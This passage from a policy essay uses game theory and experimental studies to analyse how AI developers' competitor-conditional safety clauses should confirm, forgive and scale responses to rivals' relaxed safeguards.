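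Better evidence may protect against mistaken relaxation with smaller drawbacks than requiring more rivals to cross. The outside check in the previous section cut false alarms to 1% and detection to 81%. At those rates, B would relax by mistake in 6% of quarters under the "any one" rule, and a lone offender would still lose 2.7 points.

The 3% figure also depends on the mistakes being independent. A test that misreads one kind of safeguard would wrongly flag every company using that safeguard. If the six rivals formed three pairs, each sharing the same safeguards, and B always flagged both members of a pair together, B would wrongly find two or more breaches in 14% of quarters, and requiring two breaches would give no more protection than requiring one.

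The risk grows when all seven developers have clauses. If each judges the other six separately, they make 42 judgements a quarter, with an 88% chance that at least one is a false alarm. Under an "any one" rule, at least one developer would relax by mistake in most quarters and give the others a real breach to respond to. If all seven relied on a shared verdict about each company, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 30%.

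### A response that cannot be aimed

The table assumes that B's response harms the offender, A, as much as it would if there were only two developers. But when B relaxes its safeguards, everyone else in the market also loses business and faces more danger.

Suppose a full relaxation by one company still makes the others lose 4 points a quarter in total, now split evenly among six companies. If B responds to A's breach by fully relaxing, A loses 0.67 points, while the five companies that did nothing lose 3.33 between them. A's loss is worth 0.6 points today, far less than the 2 points it gained. At least four of A's six rivals would have to respond to deter it.

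*The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, studies a similar problem. Its players cooperate as long as enough of the others did so in the previous round. Defectors exploit players who tolerate a few of them, while players who tolerate none stop cooperating as soon as one appears, which is more likely in a larger group. For years, the usual conclusion was that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve except in small groups.

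Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, pointed out that this conclusion rested on models in which players either cooperate fully or not at all. Takezawa and Price allowed any level of cooperation in between. According to Takezawa's summary of a talk on the work, the results change significantly if players adjust gradually to the others' average contribution instead of switching at a threshold.

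In the running example, suppose A drops its safeguards for one quarter, and all seven developers then follow the same clause. Each would have earned 30 points in total if nobody had relaxed.

| Clause that all seven follow | What happens | A's total | Each other developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match any one rival that relaxes | All seven have no safeguards from the third quarter on | 12.2 | 11.9 |
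| Match if at least two relax | Nobody responds | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| Match the average of the other six | All seven settle at six-sevenths of full safeguards | 29.1 | 26.8 |

Matching the average is just enough to deter A, and it avoids a collapse. However, the damage is permanent, because full matching passes A's shortfall around the group without reducing it.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) measures how leniency affects the incentive to defect in a game where each player can pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by λ and shared equally. If one of eight players stops paying for good and *k* of the others continue, the defector collects λ*k*/8 a round. With a multiplier of 4 and payments of 1, each player earns 3 a round when all cooperate. A defector earns 3.5 if the other seven all keep paying, 3 if one of them stops, and less than 3 only if at least two stop.

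People also find it harder to cooperate in larger groups even when the incentives are no worse. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with groups of different sizes. They held constant the payoffs when everyone cooperates, when everyone defects and when one player defects alone, so cooperation required the same patience in every group. Cooperation still fell as they added players. They attribute this to uncertainty about what the others will do, and A faces the same uncertainty in guessing whether four of six rivals would respond. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, warn that mechanisms proposed for large-scale cooperation often stop working quickly as groups grow. The problem is less severe in frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading companies, but going from two companies to six already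 makes cooperation harder.

### What extra rivals do to the race

An extra developer also changes how hard the others race. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

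| Number of labs | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

Each lab weighs only its own share of the danger it creates, which is half with two labs and a quarter with four. Each extra lab is also another rival to beat to the prize. In these figures, the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase in risk comes from how the labs behave. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, up to five labs, the most Gan tests.

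The direction of the result is more informative than the percentages. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calibrated the model to reproduce it. Each lab in the model also fixes its spending permanently, so none can respond to another as it would under a clause.

When one of three labs in the model unconditionally cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk fell to 57%. A rule binding all three would have brought it down to 6%. For small cuts, rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each surviving lab keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of labs. That is 3 times for three labs and 35 times for seven. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Small unilateral steps are therefore more likely to invite exploitation in a crowded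 field, which is a reason to keep some conditional response.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the companies in races of two to five. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending in each round. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything, with a probability that rises with the share of rounds it played unsafely.

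The races with three or more companies used two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding companies did not consistently make either model less safe. The prompt's description of the executive mattered far more. When GPT-5.4-nano was in the lead, it chose the unsafe option 3% of the time if its executive was described as risk-averse and 99% if described as risk-seeking.

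This is weak evidence about group size because the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. In their two-player races, the opponent's last move barely predicted either model's next move, although it was the best predictor for human players, so a clause that threatens a response might have had little effect on these two models. Models can also misunderstand the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules almost perfectly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

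### Making the offender carry more

A group can avoid punishing innocent members by shifting the burden onto the offender instead of letting everyone do less. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, designed a rule for this, which they call linear compensation:

1. The players agree on a target contribution for each of them.
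2. After each period, they work out each player's shortfall, meaning what the player owed minus what it contributed. Contributing extra counts as a shortfall of zero.
3. For the next period, each player owes its target plus a factor times the difference between its own shortfall and the average shortfall.
4. Once everyone has contributed what they owe, the duties return to the targets.

Suppose three gardeners owe 10 baskets of carrots each and share the harvest equally. Berta delivers only 7, so her shortfall is 3 and the average shortfall is 1. The next year, each gardener's obligation changes by 1.2 times the difference between their own shortfall and the average. Berta then owes 12.4 baskets and the other two owe 8.8 each, so the total is still 30. If a basket is worth the work of growing it, Berta saved 3 baskets of work and lost 1 from her share of the harvest, for a gain of 2. If next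 year counts 0.9 times as much as this year, the extra 2.4 baskets are equivalent to a loss of 2.16 today, so she ends up worse off. When all players benefit equally, any factor greater than 1 divided by the weight on the next period is enough to deter a shortfall. Here that threshold is about 1.11. The rule also deters groups of players from falling short together.

The other gardeners do less work in the second year without breaking the agreement, because their duties fell, and this prevents a cascade. A competitor-conditional clause could do the same by counting a rival's relaxation as a breach only if it went further than the rival's own clause allowed. In the seven-developer example, A could then restore its safeguards after one quarter and the other six would follow, even under "any one". Each developer would have to know what the others' clauses permitted, which is easier if they publish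 them and share a verdict.

The rest of the rule is harder to apply to safeguards. If A dropped its safeguards entirely, it would owe about twice the full level in the next quarter, which is impossible. Without that extra burden, A would lose only about 0.6 points from the others' small reductions. Safeguards also do not add up like carrots, since one company's extra filters cannot make up for another's unguarded model. The rule would better suit shared costs such as joint testing or safety research, where a developer that relaxed could owe a larger part of the bill. Even then, the developers would have to agree on targets first and be able to see what each had contributed.

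### Promising to hold if enough others do

A drafter can also ask how many companies must keep their safeguards for a developer to keep its own. The economists Philipp Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler tested a version of this in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018). Each participant states how many people must contribute for them to do so too, and the mechanism finds the largest group whose conditions are all met. Participants contributed more than under ordinary voluntary giving.

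*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) applies conditional promises to emissions. In its simplest game, two regions each cut emissions by 30% when they act alone, although both would be better off if both cut by 60%. When one region cuts by 60%, the other earns 0.775 by staying at 30%, but only 0.748 if it also cuts by 60%, so neither wants to go first. If each makes a binding promise to cut by 60% provided the other does, neither risks making the larger cut alone.

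No one can enforce such promises between AI developers, so the thresholds they choose must make the promises worth keeping. Suppose all seven developers keep their safeguards only while all seven do. A company that relaxes gains 2 points in the first quarter, but the arrangement then collapses and it loses 2 points in every later quarter, a loss with a present value of 18 points. This is a very strong deterrent, but one mistaken finding that a developer has relaxed, if everyone believes it, is enough to bring down safeguards across the industry.

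If each developer instead requires only five developers, including itself, to keep their safeguards, it relaxes only when at least three of its six rivals have relaxed. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each rival, a developer would wrongly count three breaches in about 0.2% of quarters. Two developers could relax without setting off a response. The remaining five would each earn 1.67 points a quarter, which is less than 3 but more than the 1 point they would get if everyone relaxed. A third developer that relaxed would gain 2 points at once but lose 0.67 points in every later quarter, a total loss worth 6 points today, so the five have reason to keep their safeguards.

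## Forgiving doubtful and accidental breaches

Even with an outside check and a well-chosen threshold, a developer will sometimes respond to a breach that its rival never intended or never committed. B may misread A's conduct. A may also lose a safeguard by accident, such as when a faulty software update switches off the filter that screens users' questions. A developer that follows tit for tat treats both as deliberate breaches.

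### How one mistake turns into a feud

Suppose A and B both follow tit for tat, and a faulty update leaves A without safeguards in the second quarter. B has its own accident in the sixth.

| Quarter | A's safeguards | B's safeguards | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Full | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | None, by accident | Full | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | Full | None, copying A | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | None, copying B | Full | 5 | −1 |
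| 5 | Full | None, copying A | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | None, copying B | None, by accident | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | None, copying B | None, copying A | 1 | 1 |

From the second quarter to the fifth, the companies alternate between earning 5 points and −1, an average of 2 each. B's accident then happens just as B is due to restore its safeguards. Each company now copies a rival with no safeguards, so both earn 1 point a quarter until one of them makes another mistake. If A had instead wrongly believed that B kept its safeguards in the fifth quarter, A would have kept its own in the sixth, and both companies would have gone back to earning 3.

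If mistakes keep happening, the companies move among these three states. One mistake takes them from full safeguards to alternation. The next is equally likely to take them to full safeguards or to none, and a mistake when neither has safeguards returns them to alternation. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time with full safeguards on both sides, half alternating and a quarter with no safeguards. They average ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 2 points.

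A lower error rate only delays this result. If each company misreads the other in 5% of quarters, the expected average after *t* quarters is 2 + 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, which is about 2.7 points after one year and 2.1 after five. If each misreads the other in 1% of quarters, the average is still about 2.7 after five years, but it also approaches 2. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, reported that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise (random errors like these). The delay still matters to a company that discounts the future. If each quarter counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the company's expected total is 25.3 points with 5% errors, 28.5 with 1%, and 30 with none.

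### Rules that absorb a mistake

Molander's remedy is generosity, meaning that B answers most breaches but lets some go, whatever their cause. In the running example, forgiving a share *g* of breaches at random cuts A's expected loss from 3.6 points to 3.6 × (1 − *g*). That loss exceeds A's gain of 2 only while *g* is below 1 − 2 ÷ 3.6, so B can forgive about 44% of breaches before A gains by relaxing first. A can't get around this limit by changing which quarters it relaxes in, because B looks only at A's previous quarter and every relaxed quarter brings the same gain and the same expected loss.

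In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that generous players of this kind displaced strict ones in simulated populations where players made errors. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, documentation for a software library that runs such games, gives the forgiveness rate as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). T is a player's score for relaxing its safeguards while the other keeps them, R for both keeping them, P for both relaxing them, and S for keeping them while the other relaxes. The running example's scores (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = −1) give 50%, and discounting the next quarter lowers that to 44%.

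The 44% must include every breach that goes unanswered, even those B never notices. In the earlier example with an outside check, A expected to lose 2.88 points by relaxing, so B could forgive at most 31% of the breaches it confirmed. When B judged alone, A expected to lose 2.52 points, and the limit was 21%. The next table is for the earlier case where each company misreads the other in 5% of quarters and both are equally generous.

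| Share of apparent breaches forgiven | Long-run average per quarter | A's net loss from relaxing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 0.43 |
| 35% | 2.84 | 0.11 |

Most of the benefit comes from a little forgiveness. Forgiving one apparent breach in ten recovers half a point a quarter, while going from 25% to 35% adds only 0.07 and removes most of the remaining deterrence. Choosing at random which breaches to forgive is awkward, because a company would have to respond to one breach, ignore an identical one, and explain that to its board. But if forgiveness followed a pattern, A could work out in which quarters a breach would go unanswered.

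Contrition, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed and the anthropologist Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, involves no randomness. Each company starts in good standing. It loses that standing if it relaxes without justification, and regains it by keeping full safeguards for a quarter. A company relaxes only when it is in good standing and its rival is not. After A's accident, B relaxes for one quarter, which is justified, and A keeps its safeguards in place because it knows it was at fault. Both companies have full safeguards the following quarter. Because B answers the breach in full, a deliberate breach would still leave A 1.6 points worse off.

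Contrition works only if the companies agree on who was at fault. If B wrongly believes that A has relaxed, A sees B's response as unprovoked, and the feud resumes. Contrition therefore depends on the shared verdict recommended in the section on confirming breaches. It works even if the verdict is wrong, provided A accepts it. An innocent A would lose 4 points in one quarter, but the feud would not resume.

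Nowak and Sigmund proposed a different rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). A player repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches if it did not. They simulated many strategies competing under mutation and selection, and reported the "unexpected success" of this one, which they called Pavlov. In the running example, a company repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 1 or −1. If A relaxes its safeguards by accident, it earns 5 and stays relaxed, while B earns −1 and relaxes too. Both then earn 1, and both switch back to full safeguards.

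This repairs a mistake quickly, but it deters too little here. A gains 2 points by relaxing its safeguards. A quarter later it earns 1 point instead of 3, but that loss is worth only 1.8 points today, so A still comes out ahead. A rival that never restored its safeguards would do even better, because B would return to full safeguards every other quarter. The rival would alternate between earning 5 points and 1, an average of 3, the same as if both companies were careful.

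The simplest remedy is tit for two tats, in which B responds only if A has relaxed in each of the last two quarters, so an isolated mistake draws no response. But if A knows the rule, it can relax every other quarter without ever drawing a response, which raises its total from 30 to 40.5 points and lowers B's to 8.9.

The table shows the losses from one accidental lapse by A if both companies follow the same rule and make no further mistakes. B cannot tell an accident from a deliberate breach, so if A's total is above 30, A would also gain by relaxing on purpose.

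| Rule | What follows A's lapse | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | They alternate forever | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| Generosity (25% forgiven) | They alternate until one forgives | 28.7 | 25.1 |
| Contrition | B responds once, then both keep full safeguards | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both relax for a quarter, then both restore | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Tit for two tats | Nothing | 32.0 | 26.0 |

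Contrition has the smallest combined loss of the rules that still deter A.

### How the rules fare against real opponents

These totals assume that both companies follow the same rule, but a developer can't choose its rivals' clauses. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which submitted computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and tit for tat won both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replayed the second tournament 25,000 times with its 63 original entries, and tit for tat won 63% of the runs. When they gave every move a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite, cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place.

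The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated on 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat, and in general the programs that cooperated a little less than their opponents did better. Knight and colleagues point out that the entrants had no reason to plan for errors, so the result probably understates what forgiving programs can do. In a version without noise but with extra strategies, a generous relative of tit for tat came first, ordinary generous tit for tat third and tit for tat fourth. This suggests that forgiveness did little harm there even without accidental defections.

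Axelrod had already looked for a remedy for noise. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes his program, which could run all 63 entries with an adjustable amount of noise. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which higher-scoring strategies become more common over time. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit for tat restored cooperation faster when they had. Pavlov was not robust.

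This distinction applies quite well to the AI companies. OpenAI's section 4.3 makes no allowance for accidents, so OpenAI has not adapted to noise, and generosity is currently the better choice for its rivals. Contrition becomes more attractive as more companies write it into their policies.

People seem to become lenient without being told to. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move, in most sessions one time in eight. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, 63% to 77% of players kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection,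 compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors.

One of their treatments is close to the running example. Cooperating gave the partner twice as many points as the player gave up, just as A gives up 2 points for full safeguards that are worth 4 to B. In that treatment, 75% of players cooperated in the first round, but only 49% of all moves were cooperative. The highest-scoring strategy that players used was lenient at first and then unforgiving. It cooperated until two consecutive rounds had each included a defection, then never cooperated again. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that it earned 9.0 points a game, compared with 8.7 for tit for tat and 8.5 for always defecting.

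The forgiving strategies earned the most only where cooperation was worth more. When cooperating gave the partner four times its cost, tit for two tats earned 29.7 points and always defecting earned 21.0. So at the running example's payoffs, the experiment supports being slow to anger more than being fast to forgive. It found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even in the treatment where theory allowed it. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one replication of the main experiment and records it as successful.

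### Forgiving a rival that is pulling ahead

In the running example, A's gain from a relaxed quarter ends with the quarter, but in a race it can become a lasting lead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. The race had the same basic rules as the one Pham and colleagues gave to language models, with unsafe development moving a company half a step further each round. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

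The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. They chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses and found support for neither. Participants were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

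An unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4 in a model that also included the player's own last move and position in the race. Someone who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and in another model that allowed some pairs to be generally less safe than others, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

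The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full model (p = 0.048 versus p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had just played safe. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, those who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often.

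If people acting as companies tend to respond in kind even without a clause requiring it, a company that wants to forgive breaches should commit to doing so beforehand, because its managers will find it harder to hold back once a rival has shipped a product without safeguards. The subjects in the race saw each other's moves exactly, so they had no reason to suspect a mistake. Managers who know that their information about rivals is unreliable might be more patient, as the Harvard subjects were.

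In this race, though, a player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe opponent and then plays safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, at little risk. So forgiving even one breach could decide the race, and the 44% limit would be far too generous. If the opponent answers with one unsafe move of its own, the two are level again. How much a developer should forgive depends on how long a lead lasts, which is disputed for AI companies. A drafter who expects leads to last should forgive only small or brief lapses, or require the offender to give back the time it gained.

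### Putting forgiveness into a clause

Tit for two tats becomes workable if the drafter counts breaches over a period, so that A can't escape by alternating:

> We will not relax our safeguards in response to a rival's first confirmed breach. We may respond to a second breach by the same rival within twelve months of the first.

With a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, B would respond by mistake to a given careful rival about once every five years if it answered every breach it found, but about once every thirty years under this wording. As with the rules that count rivals, the thirty-year figure holds only if the mistakes are independent, so the second confirmation should rest on fresh evidence.

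An allowance for accidents needs a definition of an accident that a rival can't stretch:

> We will not treat a lapse as a breach if it lasted no more than fourteen days, the rival disclosed it promptly, and an evaluator that both companies recognise found that it was not deliberate.

The fourteen days should run from the start of the lapse. If they ran from its discovery, a company would benefit from not looking hard for lapses. The disclosure condition matters because companies would have less reason to reveal their own failures, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did in 2026, if an admission gave competitors permission to relax their safeguards. An accident can also release a company from a promise to keep safeguards up, since one competitor's publicised failure could be enough to suspend Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors.

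Contrition translates into a promise about the developer's own mistakes:

> If a rival relaxes its safeguards in response to our own confirmed lapse, and by no more than we did, we will not treat its response as a breach.

A loses no deterrence by making this promise, because it still responds to every breach it did not provoke. A company can also make the promise alone. If B follows plain tit for tat, A's promise ends the feuds that start with A's lapses, but not those that start with B's. Other developers would have to make a similar promise about responses they only observe. Otherwise, C could treat B's justified response to A as a new breach.

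The obvious objection to any published allowance is that rivals will use it up on purpose. Under the twelve-month wording, A could relax every fifth quarter and never face a response. Its total would rise from 30 to 34.9 points and B's would fall to 20.2. A would gain more this way than by saving its allowance for a real accident. A deliberate breach gains it 2 points, and having no allowance left for the next four quarters loses it about 0.6 points on average if it has a 5% chance of an accident each quarter.

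Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects faced a similar temptation. In every version of their game, alternating between cooperation and defection beats tit for two tats. In the treatment closest to the running example, the best lenient strategy in use earned 5.3% less than a strategy that defected first and then played leniently. The researchers found no evidence that players used either of these exploitative strategies, but a typical decision took players 1.3 seconds. A company with months to study a competitor's published policy would probably find the loophole.

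The drafter can reduce the gain from staging an accident by forgiving only short lapses. A fourteen-day lapse is worth about 0.3 points to A, compared with 2 for a whole quarter, so even a company that abused the accident allowance every quarter would gain only about 3 points in total. The evaluator can also deter staged accidents without catching all of them. If it exposes more than 56%, and B responds to those, A does better not to stage them. This is equivalent to the 44% limit, since an evaluator that exposes 56% of staged accidents misses the other 44%.

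For longer lapses, B could forgive A on the condition that A makes up for the lapse. A could delay its next release long enough to cancel its advantage, or pay for testing that benefits both companies. This should set A back by more than the 2 points it gains by relaxing but less than the 3.6 it loses if B responds. A company that relaxed on purpose would then end up worse off, and one that lapsed by accident would still rather make up for it than face the response. B would not recover the 4 points it lost from the lapse, but it would not have to lower its own safeguards.

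## How far to relax: the rival's actual level or the whole requirement

A developer that responds to a rival's breach must choose how far to lower its own safeguards. In the running example, safeguards have mostly been either fully in place or fully absent. A real rival is more likely to loosen a filter than to remove it, and the developer can respond with anything from a small adjustment to dropping the whole requirement.

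### Four sizes of response

If A relaxes, B can:

1. drop its own requirement altogether, however little A relaxed;
2. go down to A's actual level, which is full matching;
3. copy only a fraction of A's relaxation, so that the matching rate *k* is below 1;
4. go down but stay a fixed margin above A.

OpenAI promises the fourth, although it does not say how large the margin would be.

Suppose A lowers its safeguards from 1 to 0.8 for one quarter, which gains it 0.4 points, and then restores them. B responds a quarter later.

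| B's rule | B's level after A's breach | Cost to A in today's points | A's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the requirement | 0 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Match A's level | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| Copy 60% of A's relaxation | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Stay 0.1 above A | 0.9 | 0.36 | +0.04 |

Dropping the whole requirement is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the penalty is the same for a small breach as for a large one. A ends up 3.2 points behind if it relaxes by 0.2 but only 1.6 behind if it relaxes completely, so if it has to cut something to meet a launch date, it might as well cut everything. Mistakes by B also do more harm. If B misreads a small change at A, both companies lose as much as they would from a real collapse in A's safeguards.

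B's safeguards may be pointless if the rival has none, but they still do some good if the rival has four-fifths of them. Section 4.3 seems to allow for this, since OpenAI would adjust the level it requires "accordingly". Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors and delay is closer to the first rule, because a competitor that narrowly misses the standard suspends the commitment just as a reckless one would.

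### The usable range for the matching rate

If A relaxes by *x*, it gains 2*x*. B then relaxes by *kx*, and A loses 4*kx* a quarter later, which is worth 3.6*kx* today. A is worse off overall if *k* is above 2 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.56. Because *x* cancels out, the same *k* deters relaxations of any size.

This is the 44% limit on forgiveness in another form. In the running example, A loses as much on average when B copies 60% of every breach as when B answers 60% of breaches in full. Copying part of every breach means B doesn't have to choose at random which ones to forgive, but B must know how far A has relaxed as well as whether A has relaxed at all.

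Partial matching also makes a feud die out. If each company copies 60% of the other's relaxation and A accidentally loses all its safeguards for one quarter, the relaxations that follow shrink from 0.6 to 0.36 to 0.22, and fall below 0.1 in the sixth quarter. A's total is 29.8 points and B's is 25.9, a combined loss of 4.3, compared with 20 under full matching. Contrition reduces the loss slightly further, to 3.8, but requires the companies to agree on who was at fault.

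The upper limit on *k* comes from errors of measurement. Suppose each company overstates the other's relaxation by *e*. If both have relaxed by *r*, each believes the other has relaxed by *r* + *e* and copies a share *k* of that. They stop moving when *r* = *k*(*r* + *e*), which gives

*r* = *ke* ÷ (1 − *k*).

The next table uses an error of 0.1. The second column assumes that A relaxes completely for one quarter and then restores its safeguards permanently.

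| Matching rate | A's net result from relaxing once | Relaxation at which both settle | Points each earns per quarter there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | −1.6 | No safeguards left | 1.0 |

Two companies can lose all their safeguards without either committing a breach. If each fully matches the other's relaxation and adds an error of 0.1 every quarter, both go from full safeguards to none in ten quarters. If each matches only part of the other's relaxation, earlier errors shrink with each round of matching and stop accumulating.

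The upper limit on *k* depends on how much erosion the drafter will accept. If the companies must not settle more than a quarter of the way down, *k* can be at most 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + *e*). With an error of 0.1, that limit is 0.71, so the usable range is 0.56 to 0.71. With an error of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.56, which leaves no usable range.

Imperfect detection also narrows the range by raising the minimum B must copy to deter A. With the outside check described earlier, A's relaxing raises the chance that B responds by 80 percentage points, so the minimum is 69%. When B judges alone, the minimum is 79%, which is already too high for an error of 0.1. A drafter without an outside evaluator would have to accept more erosion or less deterrence.

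Errors can do this damage even if they average out to zero. Suppose B's reading of A's safeguards is 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half. When A has full safeguards, B relaxes in response to the low readings but can't raise its own safeguards above full in response to the high ones. On average, B relaxes as much as it would if it always overstated A's relaxation by 0.1.

### What research on graded cooperation adds

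*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* points out that most theoretical work on punishment has treated both cooperation and punishment as all or nothing. Its counterexample is a shared house where some people clean thoroughly, some almost as well, some a little and some not at all. A person there can cheat by doing slightly less than everyone else.

In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt studied this kind of cheating, which they called short-changing, in a model where players choose how much to invest in each other. They proposed a strategy called raise-the-stakes, which offers a little at first and increases its offer whenever the partner matches it. Starting small limits what a player loses if a stranger doesn't cooperate.

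Short-changing is a problem for developers that already have full safeguards. If A always stays 0.05 below B and B matches A fully, both lower their safeguards in steps of 0.05 until none are left. If B copies only 60% of A's relaxation, it tolerates a small amount of cheating but the decline stops, with A at 0.875 and B at 0.925.

The rules in this section resemble the linear strategies that Lindi Wahl and Martin Nowak analysed in 1999. In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, a player using such a strategy responds to a cooperation level of *x* with a level of *px* + *q*(1 − *x*), where *p* is its response to full cooperation and *q* its response to none. If *p* is 1, the matching rate is 1 − *q*, so a developer with a rate of 0.6 keeps 40% of its safeguards even when its rival has none.

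### How large a margin has to be

A margin can also stop errors from accumulating if it is large enough. Suppose B's safeguards drop from 1.0 to 0.8 and each company underrates the other's safeguards by 0.2. Both promise to stay 0.1 above the other, a margin smaller than the error. A believes B is at 0.6, so it goes down to 0.7. B then believes A is at 0.5 and goes down to 0.6, and both companies believe they are keeping their promise.

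| Margin | B's first move | A | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each response lowers the level by the misjudgement minus the margin. A margin equal to the misjudgement stops the descent at once, and a larger one makes the companies raise their level again. Any margin, including the one in the first row, would satisfy OpenAI's promise to be "more protective".

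If the companies judge each other accurately, a large margin lets A permanently relax by the full margin without B responding. With a margin of 0.1, A's total rises from 30 to 32 points and B's falls to 26. With a margin of 0.2, A gets 34 and B gets 22. A would not relax further, because it would lose 1.8 points for each additional point it gained. The drafter therefore wants a margin about as large as the likely misjudgement, which nobody knows precisely.

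The example assumes that the companies underrate each other's safeguards. There is reason to expect this, because each knows its own safeguards in detail but sees only some of the other's. Governments have had the same difficulty with each other's weapons. George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* studies states that try to influence each other's arms levels through actions instead of negotiation. In their definition, an arms race requires only that each side would rather escalate together than reduce alone. The running example meets this condition, since a developer earns 1 point when both relax and −1 when only the other does.

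Downs and Rocke simulated such races with a bias built into the states' judgement. They say that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. When its rival slows its build-up, one of their simulated states moves only halfway toward the rival's last step, which is partial matching applied to concessions. Their earlier article with Randolph Siverson, *Arms Races and Cooperation*, separates several sources of uncertainty, including deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation. Better testing would help most with imperfect intelligence, and less if two companies had the same facts about a safeguard but disagreed about how useful it was.

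A shared verdict would help here too, even if it was mistaken. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a handbook chapter on the economics of conflict, finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. In the margin example, if an evaluator told both companies that it had put B at 0.6, B would have a chance to show that it was really at 0.8 before A moved.

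### Ignoring gaps that may not exist

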